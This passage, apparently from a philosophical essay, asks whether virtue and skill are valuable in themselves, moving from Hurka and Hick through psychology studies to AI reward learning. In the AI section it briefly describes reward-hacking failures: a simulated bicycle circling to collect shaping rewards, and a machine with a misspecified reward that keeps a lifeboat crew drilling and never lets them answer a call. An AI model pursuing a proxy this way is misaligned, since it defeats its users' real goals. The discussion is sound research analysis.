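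Mackie first considers the instrumentalist objection that benevolence may be good only because it makes people happier, in which case it would be absurd to keep misery in existence so that people could be benevolent. He doesn't press this, since a believer can plausibly deny that benevolence is merely a means. His main objection is that second-order evils, such as cruelty and cowardice, also exist, and the same storm that makes one man a hero makes another push a child out of the way. A defender then needs something still more valuable, usually free will, to justify these evils.

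### Why nobody should want a disaster

Mackie lets the believer assume that sympathy is good in itself, but Hurka shows that even then suffering may not be justified. In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), he defends what he calls a comparative principle, that a good attitude is always less good than its object is good or bad. Your compassion for someone in pain is good, but not as good as the pain is bad. Shame is another of his examples, since it can't be better to have a cruel impulse and be ashamed of it than never to have had the impulse.

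Suppose the suffering in a shipwreck counts as −100. A woman on shore hears about it and feels compassion, which counts as +10. If she had enjoyed the news instead, her malice would have been an evil, say −10.

| What happens | Suffering | Her attitude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wreck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A wreck that she never hears of | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A wreck, and she feels compassion | −100 | +10 | −90 |
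| A wreck, and she enjoys the news | −100 | −10 | −110 |

Once the ship has gone down, it is better that she cares. But the total is still −90, so nobody should want the wreck for the sake of her compassion. Even if her compassion were worth 99, the highest whole number the principle allows, the total would be −1. We can therefore give virtue a value of its own without having to welcome disasters that bring out the best in people.

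A person who wanted the wreck for this reason would also be less virtuous than she supposed. Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, says that ideally people care about things in proportion to how good or bad they are, so a pain five times worse than another should trouble us five times as much. She should therefore hate the wreck ten times as much as she welcomes her own compassion for its victims. If she still hopes for the wreck, she cares too much about her own goodness, as Williams's self-indulgent man does.

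Compassion is also painful. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, explains that on Hurka's view sympathetic pain is good because it is a fitting response to something bad, and bad because it is pain. Hurka points out that people sometimes hide their troubles from friends to spare them this pain. If the woman's distress counts as −4, the total falls to −94. Hiller finds it odd to call one state both good and bad, and suggests that sympathetic pain may simply be bad. We might think it good only because it tends to accompany other good things, such as wishing someone well or helping them. If her distress is simply bad, it makes the total −104 unless her good wishes make up for it.

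Hurka's rule in *Value Theory*, that each attitude is worth less than its own object, is too weak when there are more people on the shore. If twelve people feel compassion worth 10 each, each attitude satisfies the rule, but together they are worth +120, and the wreck leaves the world 20 units better off. That can't be right, because a disaster doesn't become good when enough people feel compassion for its victims. We would need a stronger rule, that all the good attitudes to an evil, added together, are worth less than the evil is bad. This rule seems at least as plausible as the original.

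A danger that comes to nothing is different again. Suppose that the trawler is in trouble and the lifeboat saves everybody. The crew's fear and cold count as −5 and the volunteer's courage as +10, so the night comes out 5 units better than a quiet one. Does this mean she may hope for emergencies, as long as they end well? She would have to be very sure of the ending. If the chance that everyone drowns is *f*, the expected total is:

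10 − 5 − 100*f*

This is positive only if *f* is below 5 per cent, and few rescues are that safe. The people on the trawler would also bear nearly all the risk for the sake of someone else's character. If she wants the excitement of the surf, she can get it in a race, where people choose the risks for themselves.

Hurka's principle covers attitudes but not skill, because he counts achievement as a separate good. So it leaves open whether brilliant seamanship could be worth more than 100 units, in which case we might be glad the wreck happened. Hardly anyone would be, which suggests that a similar limit applies to any skill whose purpose is to prevent harm. This limit makes sense if the skill gets its value from being part of a rescue, because a rescue is worth carrying out only if someone is in enough danger to justify the effort.

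Some Aristotelians would refuse to do this calculation. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good*, a reply to Hurka, defends the view that virtue has a different kind of value from states of affairs, and in some sense a greater one. If so, we can't simply subtract 10 from 100. But Aristotle thought it mad to start a war just to be brave in it, so an Aristotelian can reject Hurka's arithmetic and still agree that nobody should want the wreck.

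Hurka offers a reason to think that compassion is worth even 10. According to the review of *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he asks us to choose between creating a world of benevolent people and a world without benevolence. He suggests that most of us would create the benevolent one, because we assume that benevolence is good in itself and good for those who have it. As with the isolation test, readers have to ignore how much more pleasant kind neighbours are. But if the result holds, the volunteer would lose something of real value when the wrecks stopped, even though she should be very glad to lose it.

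### What a defender of Hick can answer

Hick could accept every total in the table and still argue that hardship may form a lasting character, so that a person responds well for decades to other things, many of them good. He doesn't have to claim that people's compassion for each disaster justifies it. Suppose a shipwreck at twenty harms a man by 100 units but makes him kinder for the next thirty years, and the added kindness is worth 10 units a year. The total is +200. This doesn't break Hurka's rule, because the later kindness isn't directed at the shipwreck.

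But the shipwreck is now only a cause of the man's kindness, and an all-powerful God could have made him kind from the start without it. Hick replies that goodness earned by facing temptation is more valuable than goodness given ready-made. The volunteer might say the same of her ten years of drills. Hick's reply works only if being earned adds more than 100 units to the value of the man's kindness, which is a lot. And hardship doesn't reliably make people kinder. If another survivor becomes more cruel by the same amount each year, the two changes cancel out, and both men have still been through a shipwreck.

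Mackie thought God could have avoided the cruelty too. He argued that if a person can freely choose well once, he can without contradiction freely choose well every time, so God could have created only people who would. Hick answers in *The Problem of Evil* that people whose choices God had fixed in advance would be like patients carrying out a hypnotist's suggestions, who feel free but are not free in relation to the hypnotist. This is a fair reply if freedom requires that nothing settles beforehand what a person will do. Mackie didn't think it required that, and philosophers still disagree.

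A defender can also say that God had no alternative. Swinburne, in *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, argues that even a being who can do anything logically possible could achieve some good purposes only by allowing evil. Perhaps nobody can forgive an injury that never happened. This explains why forgiveness might require some evil, but not why we should want forgiveness if it does, which is the question Hurka's principle addresses.

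Internet Infidels' *A Response to Clement Dore's Soul-Making Theodicy* also raises a moral objection, that people are never obliged to cause suffering so that others can respond to it virtuously. If soul-making were important enough for God to permit shipwrecks, it is hard to see why it would never be important enough for us to cause one. A defender can reply that God's role is different from ours, as an examiner may properly set problems that the candidates ought to solve. But examiners don't usually harm other people to test the candidates.

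The same essay points out that a defence of some evils leaves others unexplained, such as a man being washed off a rock with nobody there to be brave or sorry. Hick answered that suffering has to be partly haphazard, because if it always did the sufferer good, nobody would feel pity or hurry to help. That might justify some pointless suffering, though it is less clear that it justifies as much as there is.

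Hick's final answer was that soul-making continues after death. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, he says that every Christian defence of God needs an afterlife, and he describes its end as blissful happiness, like a great banquet. If that good is infinite, it outweighs −100 or any other finite number. But it would just as easily outweigh the suffering in a world a thousand times crueller than this one. The argument also persuades only people who already believe in such an afterlife.

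Nobody at the banquet will be in danger, so people will have no use for the courage they acquired in shipwrecks. If courage is good only when used, as Aristotle's Olympic comparison suggests, God could have invited people who had never been shipwrecked. To explain why the shipwrecks were worth it, Hick has to say that having such a character, or having earned it, is good even when it is no longer needed.

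## What psychological studies show about why people try to improve

Psychologists can't settle whether people would be right to value good character they no longer need, but they can study how people think about growth and why they pursue it. Most of their studies measure something narrower than growth, such as the feeling of improving or the wish to be different.

### The feeling of growing

The American psychologist Carol Ryff developed the best-known scale of personal growth. In a 1989 paper, she argued that researchers had focused too much on short-term pleasant feelings and too little on lasting challenges such as realizing one's potential. In the Scientific American article *Is it Time for a Personal Growth Mindset?*, Scott Barry Kaufman quotes her description of someone high in personal growth, who has "a feeling of continued development", is open to new experiences and sees improvement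 in herself over time. He also adapts six questions from the scale, including whether you have really improved as a person over the years and whether you enjoy situations that make you change your old habits.

These questions measure whether people think they are gaining capacities. A skilled coxswain who reached her peak ten years ago might score low, while a man who wrongly believes he has made progress might score high. The questions also don't cover people's reasons for wanting to improve. A volunteer who wants to get better at rescuing people could give the same answers as a crewmate who would be just as happy getting better at chess.

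Ryff found that people who report continued growth also tend to report more purpose in life, better relationships and greater self-acceptance. But she counts growth as part of well-being, and these correlations can't show that she is right to do so. That is a philosophical assumption that perfectionists would welcome. She also found that growth scores fall with age, most steeply between midlife and old age, although older people say they value growth. Ryff suggests that they may have fewer opportunities to grow. If so, a low score is poor evidence that someone has stopped caring about growth.

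Researchers don't agree on how to measure personal growth. Vittersø and Straume (2017), in *Personal Growth*, write that nobody has clearly defined the concept, though it roughly means becoming a better person over the course of a life. Some researchers judge improvement by well-being and quality of life, while others look for greater complexity and better functioning. By the second standard, Dewey's burglar may count as growing if he becomes more skilled at burglary.

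### What psychologists mean by "intrinsic"

In their research on life goals, the psychologists Tim Kasser and Richard Ryan classify personal growth, close relationships and helping the community as intrinsic goals, and wealth, fame and good looks as extrinsic ones. They found that people who give more weight to the intrinsic goals tend to report greater well-being. But they classify each goal the same way whatever a person's reason for having it. A lawyer who wants to grow in order to get promoted still has an "intrinsic" goal in this sense, although she values growth as a means.

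Research on *intrinsic motivation* concerns people's reasons for acting. Psychologists usually call people intrinsically motivated when they do something for the pleasure of doing it. *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, 2019) describes two classic experiments. Nursery-school children who liked drawing became less interested in it, and drew duller pictures, after researchers gave them awards for drawing. College students who enjoyed puzzles lost interest in them after researchers paid them to solve some and then stopped paying. Other psychologists dispute how reliable this effect is, and a 2014 meta-analysis found that rewards can improve performance even when people already enjoy the task.

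Intrinsic motivation is a fact about why people do something, and it doesn't show that the activity is good. A boy can pull the legs off insects purely for the pleasure of it. Lack of enjoyment doesn't make an activity worthless either. Learning irregular verbs, for example, can be worthwhile even if nobody enjoys it.

Schwartz and Wrzesniewski think the usual concept of intrinsic motivation is too narrow even for psychology, because much of the work of becoming excellent isn't pleasant. Few medical students enjoy learning anatomy. Schwartz's seven-year-old granddaughter was intrinsically motivated to play rummy until he showed her how to play well by remembering the discarded cards. She threw down her hand and said, "I thought we were playing a game, not thinking."

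They therefore prefer to distinguish *internal* from *instrumental* motives. An internal motive is an aim closely connected with the activity, such as a teacher's wish for her pupils to learn. Her salary and long summer holidays are instrumental motives, because plenty of other jobs could provide them. This resembles the earlier distinction between a part and a replaceable means. For example, a keen gardener wants a beautiful garden, but he won't hire somebody else to produce it.

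They add that a doctor of this kind wants to be the one who cures the disease. But a doctor who minds when a colleague cures her patients has the fault that Williams called moral self-indulgence. Wanting to grow the roses yourself does no harm to the roses, but wanting to be the one who cures patients can harm them.

### The West Point cadets

Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets*, studied the motives of cadets entering a career where the stakes can be very high. Cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, study for four years and then owe the army five years' service as officers. New cadets had rated how much various reasons explained their decision to attend. The researchers treated wanting to be an army officer as an internal motive and wanting a good job later as an instrumental one.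 They followed the cadets for up to 14 years. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski report a sample of 10,238 cadets from ten entering classes, while Bownds (2014), in *Motivation not improved by multiple motives*, gives 11,320.

Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to graduate and become commissioned officers. They were also more likely to qualify for early promotion and to stay in the army after their compulsory service. Cadets with stronger instrumental motives were less likely to qualify for early promotion or to stay.

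Instrumental motives weakened the benefit of internal motives for all three outcomes. In an invented example, 70 per cent of cadets with weak internal motives graduate, however much they want a good job. Among cadets with strong internal motives, 85 per cent of those who care little about a good job graduate, but only 75 per cent of those who care a lot. Cadets with both motives would then do worse than those who simply wanted to be officers, but still better than those who didn't much want to be officers.

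This is evidence that caring about the work helps people stay in a demanding career and do well in it. It isn't proof, because nobody assigned the cadets their motives at random. Those who came to West Point for a good job may also have had better civilian offers, and an officer who leaves for one has achieved his goal. Early promotion is a better measure of how well officers did the work, but it reflects the army's opinion of young officers rather than how they behaved when lives depended on them.

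The measures were also rather crude because the researchers had to use surveys that the academy had already given. Bownds quotes them admitting that no item captured a "pure" internal motive, meaning that someone valued being a cadet for its own sake. They counted the wish to be an officer as internal because a person can't be an officer without doing what officers do.

By the study's standard, a cadet who wants to be an officer only to defend his country has an internal motive, and so does one who thinks that leading soldiers well is a fine thing to be able to do. Similarly, the instrumentalist on the lifeboat who trains only to save lives would be grouped with the volunteer who loves seamanship. The study contrasts both cadets with a recruit who joined because it would look good on a job application, so it provides little evidence about whether it helps to value one's own growth apart from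 its use.

In a study that Schwartz and Wrzesniewski also discuss, Kira Schabram and Sally Maitlis looked at animal-shelter workers who all thought of their job as a calling. Those who saw it as a practice in which they were developing and trying to excel thrived more than those who thought mainly about the contribution they would make. Perhaps caring about one's growth makes painful work easier to bear, since a worker can learn something even on a day when she can't save the animal. But workers who were already thriving may have found it easier to think about their development. And even if the attitude does help, that is an instrumental reason for having it.

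Outside motives don't always do harm. *The psychological pathways to maritime English motivation* reports a survey of and interviews with Chinese maritime cadets learning English. Pressure from certification requirements did no detectable harm to their learning, and motivation by shame did a little. These cadets had a single subject to learn and an examination to pass, whereas the West Point study covered years in which people could give up. The cadets were also surveyed only once, so the survey can't show how their motivation changed later. Still, the results are a reason not to conclude from West Point that every practical reason for learning undermines the others.

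### Which improvements people want

Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, cites a study in which 78 per cent of participants wanted more of at least one of five broad traits, such as extraversion or emotional stability. People seem less keen to become morally better. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 people who knew these participants well to rate them and say how much they wanted them to change. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after Sun and Goodwin allowed for how much of each trait a participant already had.

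These answers show which traits people want to gain, but not why. *What's In It for Me?* reports four studies of people's reasons, with a total of 966 British participants. The researchers ruled out the explanation that people are less interested in moral improvement because they think moral traits are harder to change. People saw fewer faults in their morals than in their other traits, and they expected moral improvement to do less for their well-being. They most wanted traits that they thought would help them achieve their goals, such as intelligence and efficiency, or make them happier, such as being less anxious.

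According to London Business School's *People don't prioritise morality*, the researchers' first definition of morality included self-sacrifice, which might have affected the answers by making moral improvement seem not worthwhile, so they left self-sacrifice out of the next experiment.

An instrumentalist could take this as support, at least for her account of what people want. But her best examples were of people training to save others, whereas these participants were thinking about what they would gain themselves. Honesty and compassion are among the traits that matter most to other people when something serious happens. If people chose improvements by their likely benefit to everyone, we might expect these traits to rank near the top.

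*How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, by Sun, Wilt and colleagues, reports two further studies in which 1,818 participants were asked to describe one change that would make them more moral. The most common wish was to be more compassionate, and people more often wanted to do more good than to do less harm. Their motivation depended most strongly on how much they thought the change would improve their own well-being. According to WashU's interview about the research, *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, honesty was an exception to the generally hopeful picture. People expected it to bring fewer benefits to themselves and others, perhaps because they were thinking of white lies.

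The main result can be summarised as people wanting to be moral "for their own sake", meaning for the sake of the person who improves. This is quite different from valuing morality for its own sake, though a person can do both. Someone who thinks compassion is part of a good life will expect to be better off with more of it, so the result doesn't show that people see compassion as a mere means to feeling good. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* also notes that the researchers asked about changes people would like to make, not changes they were already trying to make. It takes no effort to tell a psychologist that you would like to be kinder.

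Wanting to change seems to make some difference. *Change goals robustly predict trait growth* (2020) combines data from many people whose personalities researchers tracked over time. Over 16 weeks, those who particularly wanted to become more extraverted or emotionally stable gained about 0.16 standard deviations more than people with average goals, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past six others. For agreeableness and openness, the extra gain was about 0.05, enough to pass two. This study comes nearest to measuring growth as a lasting change, though 16 weeks isn't very long, and it doesn't show what people wanted the change for.

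A drug that enhances a trait, like the volunteer's pill, would let someone have the trait without working for it. In 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked people which of their traits they would be willing to enhance with a drug. People were more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as kindness, than traits such as memory and alertness. They would therefore probably be more willing to take a pill for seamanship than one for patience. But someone may refuse the patience pill because she fears becoming a different person or because, like many of Sun and Goodwin's participants, she thinks her character is already good enough. Her refusal therefore doesn't show that she thinks patience is worth more when earned. The drugs were also hypothetical, so nobody had to act on their answer.

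### Credit for effort that changes nothing

In *The Moralization of Effort* (2023), Celniker, Gregory and colleagues found across eight studies with 5,502 participants that people gave moral credit for effort in paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. They described two factory workers who made widgets of the same quality at the same rate, each going as fast as he could. One found the job easy and the other found it hard. People judged the one who found it hard to be more moral, even though his extra effort produced nothing. Celniker had found the same in two experiments for his thesis, *The Valorization of Effort*, even after adjusting for how warm, competent and productive people thought the workers were.

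Tissot and Roth (2025), in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, repeated the factory study with 682 people in Germany and Mexico. On a seven-point scale of traits such as honesty, participants rated the man who found the work hard 5.23 on average and the other man 4.95. The difference was about 0.3 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the 0.42 in the original study. Tissot and Roth had expected younger people to be less impressed by useless effort but found no good evidence that age made a difference.

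Participants didn't think the man they judged more moral deserved more pay. German participants thought the two men deserved about the same, and Mexican participants gave slightly more to the man who found the work easy. Celniker called the pay results "interesting and a little perplexing" in a review published with Fillon's *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?* (2025).

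The effect also seems to depend on the kind of work. In *See me, judge me, pay me*, Roth, Tissot and colleagues described office workers to 859 Americans and unpaid carers to another 701. The harder-working office worker again got more moral credit. The harder-working carer scored slightly higher for traits like honesty but no higher for traits like dedication. That small advantage disappeared when the researchers included 337 people they had excluded for not seeing the high-effort carer as making more effort. The carer who found the work easy then scored higher for dedication.

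None of these people was growing. Mark doesn't get better at making widgets, and if he finds the job hard because he is less skilled, participants gave more moral credit to the less capable man. Yet in Germany and Mexico they rated the man who found the work easy as more competent, by 6.12 to 5.23. People can evidently admire effort and skill separately, so their admiration for a volunteer who has practised hard for ten years may have little to do with how good a sailor she has become.

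People may also admire effort for a practical reason. Celniker and his colleagues suggest that people treat it as a sign that someone will cooperate, and in their research, participants were more likely to choose the hard worker as a partner in a game of trust. However, when Roth and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they would be with an assigned partner, participants preferred the one who found the work easy. Perhaps people trust a hard worker more with their money but would rather work with someone who isn't struggling.

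Some effort may simply be conformity. Lewis (2026), in *Inside the Mind*, summarises 12 studies by Emily Zohar and Michael Inzlicht with 1,957 participants. People worked harder when others did, but didn't ease off when others put in less effort. If the same is true of drills, a keen crew could raise everyone's standards even if no one had decided that seamanship is valuable in itself.

### How a means becomes an end

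In the 1930s, the American psychologist Gordon Allport described a sailor who goes to sea to earn a living and later becomes a wealthy banker. He no longer needs the sea, but he still longs for it. Allport called this *functional autonomy*, meaning that a motive can continue by itself after the need that produced it has gone. Mill had thought that people come to love virtue in much the same way, but in Allport's explanation the banker's longing need not depend on any continuing association with pleasure or money.

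Arie Kruglanski, Ayelet Fishbach and their colleagues have more recently proposed that people are intrinsically motivated when they experience an activity and its goal as one thing. They call this experience *means-ends fusion*. It should happen more easily when the activity regularly leads to the goal, the reward comes quickly, and the activity serves only that goal. If they are right, adding a second goal can weaken the activity's connection to the first. That would fit the West Point results, though that study didn't test it.

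Fusion doesn't require the original goal to disappear, so the two theories have different implications for the volunteer on a safe coast. If her love of seamanship has become functionally autonomous, she will go on taking the boat through surf. If she loves it because she experiences handling the boat and saving lives as a single activity, the love may fade when there is nobody left to save. In that case her seamanship would be like Korsgaard's frying pan, which is valued for its own sake only on the condition that it is useful.

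The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagined an adult who bribes a child with sweets to play chess until she comes to care about the game itself. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski worry that the sweets might prevent this, as the awards did with the children who liked drawing. They suggest making the early lessons more engaging instead. But MacIntyre's child dislikes chess at first, so she has no interest for the sweets to destroy, and bribing her may be less risky than bribing a child who already enjoys the game.

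If someone starts playing chess for sweets and comes to love it, her original motive doesn't show that chess is worthless. People learn arithmetic for gold stars, and nobody doubts their sums because of it. But we can check sums without asking how anyone feels about them, and we have no such check on whether chess is valuable for its own sake.

A more careful objection is that these processes would have made the volunteer love seamanship whether or not it was good in itself, so her love is poor evidence that it is. This objection seems right, and it also applied to the isolation test. It removes one reason to believe that seamanship is good in itself but gives no reason to believe that it isn't.

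MacIntyre's chess player at first wanted to win only because winning brought sweets. Now she would rather lose a brilliant game than win because her opponent knocked over the board. She has learned to notice things in chess that she couldn't see before, as Callard's music student hopes to do in music, and her love now responds to what chess is like. A miser, by contrast, can love money without having noticed anything new about it. But learning to appreciate a skill by its own standards doesn't show that those standards matter, since a burglar can also learn to tell elegant work from clumsy work.

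The volunteer could also find out how she came to love seamanship and see whether she still does. If she decides that she was only ever attached to being useful, she has learned that the love was less independent than it felt. If her love survives, she at least knows that it didn't depend on a mistake about its origin. She may still be wrong about its value, since a miser's love of money could also survive reading Allport.

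## Why choices alone do not reveal which value a person holds

Somebody who wants to know why the volunteer trains could ignore what she says and watch what she does. Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and many AI researchers do the same. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI systems with human values. Most of those papers didn't define values and relied on people's preferences instead.

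People can make the same choice for different reasons. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them for her health. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

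### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a person's behaviour, assumes that it serves her goals well, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This is useful for tasks, such as driving, that people can do better than they can explain.

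In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions would make a given way of behaving the best one. There are usually many. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they always include a function that gives every situation the same reward. If the volunteer were indifferent to everything, no choice would be worse for her than any other, so even ten years of devoted practice is consistent with indifference. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, also leaves behaviour unchanged, but this only changes the units, like counting in cents instead of dollars.

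Choices are more seriously ambiguous when one thing lies on the way to another. Amin and Singh describe an agent that walks through a grid of squares by the shortest route to a square *x*, often passing through another square, *y*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like *y* a little and choose, among equally short routes to *x*, one that goes through *y*. Similarly, the volunteer may learn seamanship only because she needs it for rescues, or she may also like it for itself.

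### Three volunteers who train for 69 hours

The earlier model of training, in which an hour of practice costs 1 unit and full competence averts a loss of 1,000 in a rescue, shows how completely behaviour can hide the difference. Suppose that the chance of a rescue is 0.2 and that three volunteers want different things:

- A cares only about averting losses, so full competence is worth 200 units to her on average.
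- B cares only about being competent, and full competence has a terminal value of 200 for her.
- C also gives competence a terminal value of 200, but only if she gains it by her own practice.

All three do the same sum, so they all train for about 69 hours, reach a competence of 0.5 and come out 31 units ahead. An observer could watch them for years without learning which was which. But they would react differently if the sea became safe, or if someone offered them a competence of 0.5 for nothing on condition that they gave up practising. (The offer is made on the original, dangerous coast.)

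| Volunteer | Training now | If nobody will ever need rescuing | If offered free competence instead of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69 hours | Stops | Accepts (100 against 31) |
| B | 69 hours | Continues | Accepts (100 against 31) |
| C | 69 hours | Continues | Refuses (0 against 31) |

The safe sea separates A from the others, and the offer separates C from the others, so an observer needs both changes to tell all three apart.

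People are rarely this single-minded. Suppose D cares about averting losses 60 per cent as much as A does, and also gives competence a terminal value of 80. At present she too values full competence at 200 and trains for 69 hours. On a safe coast, her first hour of practice would gain her only about 0.8 units and lose her 1, so she would stop, as A would. She values competence for its own sake, but not enough to practise for that reason alone. Someone who valued seamanship for itself, but only while it was useful, would also stop. This is how the owner in Korsgaard's example values her frying pan.

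If the danger increased and the chance of a rescue rose to 0.4, D and the woman with the frying-pan attitude would both train less than A. A would train for 139 hours and D for 116. The woman would stay at 69, provided that she doesn't value seamanship more as it becomes more useful.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour everywhere

Some reward functions are even harder to tell apart than those of A and B. AI researchers came across them when they tried to speed up learning by rewarding a system for progress as well as for success. In Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a simulated bicycle loses 1 point for each step it takes towards a distant goal worth 100. If a programmer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the bicycle gains 2 points by going forward and loses only 1 by going back, so it scores more by going round in circles than by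 reaching the goal. Similarly, in 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point because they hadn't penalised it for riding away from the goal.

The remedy is to take back 3 points for each step in the wrong direction. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The programmer gives every situation a number, called its potential and written Φ, and adds this to the reward for moving from one situation to another:

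extra reward = γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Here γ is the discount rate, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. When we add up the extra rewards over time, every potential except that of the starting situation is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The agent can't change the starting potential, so the extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best. Researchers call this way of adding rewards *potential-based reward shaping*.

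Suppose A's reward function also includes pleasure at getting better. Her potential is 0 when she is a beginner and 100 when she is trained, and a reward next year counts 0.9 times as much as one this year. In the year she becomes trained, she gets an extra 0.9 × 100 − 0 = 90. In each later year that she stays trained, she gets 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10. Discounted to the first year, these losses add up to −90, which cancels the initial gain. She will therefore make exactly the same choices as the original A, on any coast and with any pill on offer. Yet she sounds like somebody who values improving for its own sake, because she is delighted when she improves and a little dissatisfied whenever she stands still.

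Without discounting, the rule holds only if the process eventually ends whatever the agent does, and the potential at the end is the same however it ends, usually zero. If the volunteer's career ends with retirement, she must give back any credit for her skill when she retires. Suppose instead that she receives 200 for full competence as she improves, in addition to its usefulness, and keeps the credit. She will act as though full competence were worth 400 and train for 139 hours. A person who wants to end her life skilled can therefore behave differently from one who only enjoys improving and later gives back the credit.

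Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other added reward will change the best behaviour in some environment, unless we know more about the environments involved. B's reward function doesn't differ from A's in either of the permitted ways, so the two must act differently in some circumstances, such as when the sea is safe.

If values are only whatever explains a person's choices, then A and the woman who enjoys improving have the same values, which we have described in two ways. But the two women might feel quite different during a drill, and most people would think that a reason to say they value different things. Anyone who agrees has to accept that some facts about what people value will never show in what they do.

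### Comparisons and their limits

To learn what people value, researchers often ask them which of two examples of behaviour is better, instead of watching them act. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what various kinds of evidence would leave undetermined even with unlimited data. Perfect behaviour is among the least informative kinds, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. Behaviour with mistakes can reveal more if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but it still can't rule out potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards for individual steps without changing which actions are best.

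Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour reveal more than choices do. If people sometimes choose the worse piece, but do so less often when the difference is large, then enough comparisons determine the reward for everything that can actually happen. Perfectly accurate comparisons reveal less, because they give only the order of the pieces. The volunteer could in principle distinguish herself from the original A by comparing the moment when she improves with a moment when nothing happens. Comparing whole careers that start from the same place would not be enough, because the extra rewards cancel out by the end.

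However, this result assumes that people judge each piece only by the rewards in it, and they may not. If a researcher shows A one clip in which she learns to read the surf and another in which she drinks tea, she may well pick the first for the rescues it will make possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if people compare single steps in this way, a common learning method gives each situation a reward equal to all the reward the person expects to follow from it, give or take a constant. The method would then treat learning to read the surf as an end for A, even though she chose it as a means to rescuing people.

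This can have very bad results. In an example with the same structure as theirs, a machine waits an average of 100 steps for an opportunity, then spends one step on preparation, which scores −1, and one step at the goal, which scores 20. The cycle takes about 102 steps and scores 19, or roughly 0.19 a step. Now suppose the machine has learned to count preparation as +1 instead of −1. By its own count, staying in preparation scores 1 a step, against about 0.21 for completing the cycle, so it will prepare forever. By the person's standard, it will score −1 on every step, which is the worst it could do.

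The mistake is dangerous when preparation is burdensome but always possible, and the valuable goal it serves is rarely within reach, as with lifeboat drills. A machine that had learned from A in this way and ran a lifeboat station might keep the crew drilling and never let them answer a call. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for a simple example, though they expect similar failures in more realistic settings.

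A learned reward function can also fail when conditions change. Skalse and colleagues show that, for many kinds of evidence, a function that fits perfectly in one environment may assign almost any rewards in parts of another where the same actions lead to different results. Their proof relies on letting rewards depend on how an action turns out. In a simpler version of the problem, using the three volunteers, a machine that had watched A on the dangerous coast might attribute B's values to her. The mistake would do no harm there, but on a safe coast the machine would advise her to keep practising when practice served no purpose for her.

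### Learning more by changing the circumstances

Amin and Singh solve this by watching the same agent in several environments. A researcher can move the walls of the grid so that *y* is no longer on the way to *x*. If the agent still goes to *y* when *x* is far away, it must have liked *y* for its own sake.

The first thought experiment involves a researcher who can change anything. She finds the agent's best and worst situations by making it choose between pairs. For each other situation, she then offers a choice between staying in it and taking a gamble between the best and the worst, and she adjusts the odds until the agent no longer cares which it gets. If this happens when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best, the situation is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). She can test many situations at once, so she needs surprisingly few experiments to learn everything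 about the agent's rewards except their units.

Nobody can do this to a lifeboat volunteer, so Amin and Singh also consider a researcher with a limited choice of environments. In a simulation, they hid one square worth 10 and five squares worth 1 in a grid of 100 squares, and let a program add walls to make mazes. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to work out the rewards was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. Choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, was an effective way to identify the rewards.

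Even an observer who works with the person needs to see her in varied tasks. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a proposal in which a human and a machine act together, so that the human can actively clear up the machine's uncertainty about what she wants. Some ambiguity remains if they share only one task.

Moore's isolation test is like an imagined version of these experiments. It removes all the effects of a skill at once, as the safe sea does in the table. An actual change would have an advantage over the test, because a volunteer who kept practising would be giving up real hours instead of reporting what she imagines she would do. But removing the effects doesn't distinguish B from C in the table, since both would go on training. Only offering them competence without training reveals that C cares about how she gets it.

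The method assumes that the agent always does what is best by its own standards. The volunteer might keep training on a safe coast out of habit, and a machine would then misclassify her as B. The method also assumes that the agent wants the same things in every environment. People's values can change with their circumstances, as Allport's sailor shows, so moving the volunteer to a safe coast for ten years might change the values the experiment was supposed to measure.

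Finally, Amin and Singh attach rewards to situations rather than to the changes between them, which excludes the woman who is delighted when she improves and dissatisfied when she doesn't. It would also exclude C, unless the researcher recorded earned competence and given competence as different situations. A researcher who missed that distinction could run any number of experiments without discovering what C values.

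### Asking people directly

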